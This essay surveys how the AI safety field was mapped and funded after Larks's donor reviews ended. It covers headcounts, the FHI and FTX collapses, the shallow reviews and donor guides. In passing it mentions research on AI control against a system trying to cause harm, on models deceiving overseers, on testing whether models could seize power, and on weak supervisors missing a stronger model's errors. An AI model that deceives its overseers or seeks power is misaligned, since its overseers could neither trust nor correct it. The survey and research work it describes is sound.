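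The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, was part of FHI until 2021. It separated so that its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at DeepMind, and so that it could run its own operations without the university. GovAI had about $3.5 million, enough for two or three years. Larks thought the only possible drawback was the loss of Oxford's prestige. His review gained a section because of the split, but the number of researchers did not increase as a result.

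Dafoe's move was part of a wider shift towards companies. Tom Everitt had left the Australian National University for DeepMind by 2018. Larks gave the university its own section that year because it had produced a surprising number of relevant papers and researchers. Rohin Shah also went to DeepMind, from CHAI. Moves like these help explain why small donors had fewer places to give.

MIRI also lost some staff when it wound down its undisclosed research, so its high spending in 2020 was a poor guide to how much research it would do next.

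The LTFF made it easier to work outside any organisation. In 2018, when Larks planned his own rewards for individuals, he complained that people were either employed or not, and were paid in advance for uncertain results. The LTFF still paid in advance, but it could support people no institution had hired. Its largest grant in 2020 was $150,000 for Richard Ngo's doctorate, and it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, as much as it gave MIRI. Researchers could now hope to live on a series of grants, and by 2021 Larks regarded independent research as a viable career.

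This change made the number of organisations a worse measure of the field, because an independent researcher might publish as much as a small institute without being counted.

### Outside counts

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel measured the field by its papers, compiling a database of safety research published between 2016 and 2020. Larks used its citation counts in his 2020 edition. FHI had by far the most citations for strategy, policy and other non-technical work. GCRI came second, although it spent no more than $300,000 in any of those years. This supports Larks's view that GCRI produced a lot for its budget, but older papers and broad overviews tend to get more citations, and citation counts do not measure whether a paper reduced any risk.

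Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Jacques Thibodeau and colleagues were less selective in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They collected papers, forum posts and other writing on alignment, then used a language model to convert the papers' text into numbers. An algorithm used these numbers to sort the papers by similarity into five groups, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They concluded that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields developing at the same time.

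Their method did not depend on where an author worked, so it could include the independent researchers whom Larks tended to miss. It also avoided his informal choice of tags. But the researchers still had to decide which sources to collect, and the number of documents can grow faster than understanding does. Larks had made a similar complaint in 2018, writing that the field's new respectability had attracted weak work, including many papers amounting to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at filtering it out.

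The field is much larger under a broader definition. In 2024 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to identify safety research in a large collection of scientific papers. It found about 30,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 315% over those years, or about 33% a year. Most of these articles would not have appeared in Larks's reviews, because the observatory included work on making present-day systems reliable, whether or not concern about existential risk motivated it. Larks often excluded such work because he thought it replaceable.

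In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese counted people instead. He listed organisations, estimated how many people worked on safety at each, and arrived at about 300 technical researchers and 100 others. That year 80,000 Hours also estimated about 400 people, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000.

McAleese repeated the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and estimated that about 600 people did technical work and 500 did other work, such as governance and advocacy. The technical figure had doubled in three years, or about 26% a year. The non-technical figure had risen fivefold, probably in part because the second list of organisations was more complete. McAleese included the safety teams at AI companies, where outsiders have to guess how many employees work on safety and how much of their time they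 spend on it.

The technical headcount is the most useful of these series for judging growth, because one person made both estimates in a similar way. It can't be combined with Larks's figures to calculate a growth rate from 2016 to 2025, because his reviews give only the number of organisations he had time to cover and the budgets of those willing to share them. Neither can be converted into a number of researchers.

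Funding estimates have the same problem. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Funding appears to have fallen by a third from Larks's figure of $68.5 million for 2021, but to have more than doubled if the 2021 figure excludes CSET, a think tank concerned with national security.

### What became of the organisations of 2021

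The FTX Foundation was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 it opened its Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across several causes, including AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's whole staff resigned. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others had to worry that FTX's creditors would demand their grants back. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud.

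FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In December 2021, Larks had understood that FHI had enough money to last until it could raise funds again, which it expected to do in the new year. FHI later explained that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. GovAI, which had given up the university's prestige for independence, survived.

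A donor would not have expected this from FHI's papers or its reserves. Its research had impressed Larks for years, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years. The clearest warning was the unexplained fundraising ban. A donor could have learned more from FHI's relationship with its university than from another year of publications.

Other groups survived but changed what they did. Ought turned Elicit into a separate company in 2023, which brought in private investment. Some readers had doubted that Elicit was alignment research. That same year, ARC's team for testing AI models for dangerous abilities became an independent nonprofit, METR. Redwood became known for research on AI control, which looks for ways to stop an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its main priorities. Donors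 who gave to MIRI in 2016 for its mathematics, as Larks did, had therefore helped sustain an organisation that later took up the public campaigning he advised against.

Open Philanthropy remained a major funder and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Anthropic grew the most. It raised $124 million from investors in May 2021, more than Larks estimated the three large funders gave to all AI work that year. By 2026 it was making some of the world's most capable AI models, so it was also one of the companies whose systems worried safety researchers. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy repaid creditors partly by selling that stake for about $1.3 billion, roughly fifteen times the three funders' AI grants for 2021.

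## After 2021: the surveys and donor guides that followed

Near the end of the 2021 edition, Larks advertised for a research assistant. The field had grown while his free time had shrunk, and he was spending more of that time on collecting scattered information and less on analysis. The assistant would email organisations, look up facts on their websites and enter them in a spreadsheet. Larks thought it might be possible to find funding for the job.

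There was no 2022 edition. Larks announced on 30 August 2022 that he intended to stop, in case someone else wanted to take over. The reviews took a great deal of time, his conflicts of interest had multiplied, and he no longer needed the project to stay involved in the community. He also doubted that he could still help small donors. If Open Philanthropy or FTX already supported a large organisation, he thought they would probably give less when others gave more, so it hardly mattered which of these organisations a small donor chose. If they had rejected a large organisation, he thought a donor who disagreed with them was probably wrong. If they had never heard of a small organisation, he probably could not help either.

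This argument depended on how much money large funders had in August 2022, about ten weeks before FTX collapsed. Larks was also asking donors to trust the large funders' rejections, although his reviews had been one of the few public checks on such funders' decisions.

Two readers thought the reviews had become more useful. Sempere suggested hiring help and argued that the reviews could now do the most good by changing large funders' minds. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where Sempere worked, thought the reviews' total benefit might be higher than ever because people were making more decisions in the field. On LessWrong, one reader had never cared about the donation advice but used the reviews to catch up on papers. He or she told beginners to pick a dozen papers from each edition. Another reader had informally committed to continuing the series and asked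 when the next review was due. Larks answered that he usually aimed for mid-December, in time for the American giving season.

Larks published no further review on the EA Forum, and none is known elsewhere. Larks did keep posting on the forum, and argued in a 2023 post that public fundraising has benefits beyond the money it raises.

Larks explained himself more fully in July 2023, in reply to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023), which asked why nobody did for long-term causes what GiveWell does for global health. He wrote that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he had never known how many people they helped. They got many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors had told him, sometimes years later, that the reviews had influenced them. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a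 co-founder of DeepMind, though Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

### Larsen and Lifland's overview

Around the time Larks stopped, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which listed Larks's yearly reviews among earlier overviews. Larsen, who wrote about 85% of it, was taking part in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The two spent about 75 hours on the project.

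Its main table had 24 entries, including companies, nonprofits, university laboratories and one- or two-person projects. Larsen and Lifland gave the problem each one worked on, its approach and its approximate size. Four of the entries, slightly simplified, show the format.

| Group | Problem | Approach | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Finding out what a model knows but does not report | Theory; tests of whether language models could seize power | 3 researchers |
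| MIRI | Several, including deception by AI systems | Mathematics of goals and agency | 11 research staff |
| Ought | Supervising AI on tasks people find hard to judge | Supervising the steps of reasoning | 10 employees |
| OpenAI | Supervising AI on tasks people find hard to judge | Human feedback, then automated alignment research | About 30 alignment researchers |

Below the table, the authors judged whether each approach could work. Larsen thought the main problem ARC was working on, eliciting latent knowledge, was one of the most promising. The problem involves an AI system that predicts the world well and a second model, a reporter, that developers train to reveal the first one's latent knowledge. If they train the reporter on people's answers, it may learn to give the answer a person would believe, which can be wrong when the system has information the person lacks. A reporter that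 avoided this would make deception much easier to detect. Larsen was not sure that a solution existed even in theory.

Larsen was less hopeful about a central idea at CHAI, to which Larks had donated three years in a row. Stuart Russell had proposed a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and so has a reason to defer to the person. Larsen was about 95% confident that deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, would lead to general AI. He thought the hard part would then be getting a system to try to satisfy anyone's preferences at all, and that Russell's proposal included no method for doing that.

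Donors could learn from these opinions whether a research programme was aimed at the right problem, which a count of papers does not show. But Larsen and Lifland gave no budgets or reserves, so donors could not tell from the overview where more money would help. They warned that they knew little about academic work, that many of their opinions could easily change, and that the researchers they described had not endorsed the summaries. They posted the overview partly to get corrections, and revised the entry on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented.

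### The shallow reviews

In November 2023 Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, and a co-author who writes as Stag published the first of the yearly shallow reviews, which sort AI safety work by research agenda. An agenda is a line of research with a shared problem and method, and it may span several organisations. Leech complained that existing maps of the field were out of date and that researchers had no common record of who was doing what, which ideas people had abandoned and which they had only renamed. He included any agenda he had heard of if at least one person had recently worked on it.

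Leech mentioned "the late Larks reviews", meaning the series had ended, and wrote that directing donations was not his main aim. He advised readers who wanted to donate to consider the LTFF and a few other programmes, where specialists would choose where the money went for free.

The 2023 review had four main divisions: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. Each entry summarised an agenda in a sentence and usually gave its theory of change, or how the work is supposed to reduce the risk. Entries also had fields for some of the researchers, an estimate of full-time staff, the year's outputs, published criticisms, funders and resources. Another field was for judging each group's trustworthiness and security by Eliezer Yudkowsky's criteria, but Leech left it as a question mark to remind readers how little researchers often know about one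 another.

The resources field came closest to Larks's comparison of research with spending, but its figures were hard to use. The review listed two Redwood agendas and gave the whole organisation's budget, $5.3 million, for each. Timaeus, a new group studying how neural networks change during training, had an estimated 10 staff and $145,000. That would be $14,500 per person, so the two numbers probably measured different things. Grouping research by agenda makes related work easier to find, but organisations don't keep separate accounts for each agenda, and few outsiders can tell how much each one costs.

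Stephen McAleese, who had estimated the number of safety researchers, joined the team for the 2024 edition. The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) attributes the latest increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search, so the number of links is a poor measure of growth.

For that edition, the team collected preprints that mentioned AI safety, AI alignment or steerability in the title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added a year of material from Twitter, as well as posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Language models filtered the more than 3,000 resulting links and gave each a provisional category, and the team then went through the results by hand.

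The team divided about 70 agendas among its members and spent about two hours on each. They also tried grouping the papers with software, as Jan Kirchner and colleagues had done in 2022, but the results were not good enough to use. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

The 2025 edition also had entries on large AI companies. A table of five of these companies showed that each had less than 5% of its staff working on safety. Another list named active groups that had published no technical safety research that year, and a "graveyard" listed inactive work. Larks had recorded such gaps too, but readers had to look for them in the sections on individual organisations.

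Unlike Larks's review, the surveys leave out policy and strategy, which made up much of the output of groups such as GCRI and CSER. In 2025 Arb Research stopped collecting public funding figures, although many entries still named funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the work and also funded many of the agendas it covered.

Scientists who advise governments also arrange research by subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has chapters on assessing risks and on building trustworthy systems. A policymaker can use it to see which problems need work, but a donor still has to find out who is working on them and whether those people need money.

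A fourth shallow review had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The previous edition came out in mid-December, so the fourth may not have been due yet. Arb Research had also considered replacing the yearly post with one it would update continuously. It estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year and expected the list to eventually become too long to compile by hand, even with help from language models.

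### What an entry tells a reader

*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), a short entry from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, covers the use of weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that may fail once the answers become too difficult for people to judge. The entry's theory of change is to find better methods of supervision, check whether they keep working as models improve, and use those that do to keep stronger systems aligned. It classifies the work as engineering and as aimed at a world where alignment is of average difficulty. It names three researchers, estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on the agenda full-time, and lists four papers.

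Larks's format would have scattered these papers across several sections, so a reader would have had to search for a tag to notice that four teams were working on the same problem. The entry also explains why people think the problem matters, which Larks often left to his descriptions of individual papers.

Larks would usually have given each paper a paragraph on its argument and his opinion of it, but the entry gives only titles and authors. Readers have to open the papers to learn their findings. One of them, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, bears directly on whether the agenda can succeed. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learns more from a weak one when their knowledge differs, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If so, a weak supervisor may make the same mistakes as the model it is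 supposed to check.

The entry does not show whether 2 people or 20 produced the four papers, so a donor also cannot tell from it whether the research is good value. It lists no budget, funder or reserves, so even a donor persuaded by the theory of change would not know whom to pay.

### Invented titles in the 2025 review

A commenter on the 2025 edition found invented references in the entry on AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The commenter, who seemed to work there, wrote that all three links under the company's outputs led to real papers but that the listed titles did not exist, including "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". The entry also listed a nonexistent critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its link contained the words "example-critique", a sign that a language model had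 filled in a template. The commenter did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

Arb Research does not seem to have replied to the comment, but it corrected the entry, which now gives the papers' real titles and lists no critique. When another reader asked how much AI had helped, the team answered that they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their notes on method. According to those notes, the team used language models for one simple task at a time, such as extracting details about papers, and people closely checked the results.

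That might explain the wrong titles, but not the critique. According to the notes, the team looked for critiques with citation tools and manual searches. Neither should produce an article that does not exist, and anyone who had opened the link would have noticed the error.

The corrected review still contains at least one contradiction. The entry on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) credits a paper on the method to Nevan Wichers and colleagues, but the entry on synthetic data credits the same paper to Said Boulite and colleagues. The contradiction matters because the team hoped readers would use the review to find people to talk to.

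Larks made mistakes too. In 2021 he wrote that BERI's board advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he corrected this when a board member told him it no longer did. His errors tended to come from out-of-date information or a wrong link. Invented references are harder for readers to guard against because they look plausible. A donor who trusted the fake critique might have rated AE Studio lower for an objection nobody had made.

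### Guides for donors

Sempere had tried to evaluate organisations for donors six months before Larks's last edition. His *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) covered groups that work on the long-term future, including CSER, CSET and 80,000 Hours. He wanted to judge whether their work was worth its cost, but he couldn't get some of the information. He asked ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, for its 2020 budget and staff numbers. It didn't reply, and neither its website nor any public tax filing gave the figures. Organisations probably had more reason to reply to Larks, who published a review every year, than to a one-off set of evaluations.

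In the 2023 discussion that Eevee began, several people explained why nobody had built a permanent evaluator. Gooen said that most of the money came from a handful of funders, who had shown little interest in paying for evaluations, and that people able to do the work preferred to join a funder or do research themselves. He also thought people in the field were too friendly with one another to criticise candidly. Another commenter argued that evaluators do best when charities have a track record and do much the same work for years, and when the best charities still need money. Larks had dealt with the field's rapid changes by starting again each year, but he eventually gave up because it took too much work.

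Austin, who worked at the charitable funding platform Manifund, offered to discuss commissioning reviews for 2022 and 2023. Larsen, by then a guest manager at the LTFF, said he would love to fund an evaluator if he thought it would do the job well. But Joel Becker, who had taken early steps towards starting one, said that funders' lack of interest had held him back.

Larsen thought an evaluator should estimate how far each project lowers the probability of catastrophe, and he gave two rough examples in "microdooms", or reductions of one in a million. In the first, a campaign for AI regulation has a 4% chance of success, and the regulation would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point:

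0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

For the second, he considered a year of research by an average participant in the programme he had attended. He assumed that the field had put in 3,000 years of work, that this had solved 1% of alignment, and that solving alignment was half of what humanity needed to survive:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1.7 microdooms

On these numbers, the campaign is worth about 240 times as much as the year of research. Larsen called both estimates terrible and noted that a badly designed regulator could leave the world worse off, which would make the first figure negative. He thought ten hours' work on each estimate could narrow the uncertainty considerably. A commenter named CEvans doubted this and asked what it meant for alignment to be "50% of what is necessary".

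Dividing such figures by cost would give donors a common measure, which Larks never had. But almost every input is a guess, and a donor could reverse the ranking by changing one of them. Larks's judgements were no more objective, but readers could check the papers and budgets behind them.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, suggested the more modest standard of checking a project's earlier steps, such as how well a team identifies known viruses in genetic data. CEvans replied that inferring a lower risk of catastrophe from such results still requires several uncertain assumptions. Kaufman's standard could help a donor choose between two groups working on the same problem, but not decide which problem to fund.

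In 2024 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *The Big Nonprofits Post*, one of the most detailed guides for individual donors, and he released a new edition in 2025. He had served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders read applications and advise on how to divide its money. His guide groups organisations by type of work and includes the policy and advocacy groups that the shallow reviews leave out. For each organisation, he indicates how much more money it could use and how confident he is that donors should support it.

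Mowshowitz's guide suggests where a small donor's money might still make a difference, a question Larks thought he could no longer help with. Mowshowitz relies more than Larks did on his view of an organisation's people and plans, and does not systematically compare a year's research with a year's spending. A donor who wanted that comparison in 2025 would have had to combine his guide with the shallow review's lists of papers and then ask the organisations for their accounts.
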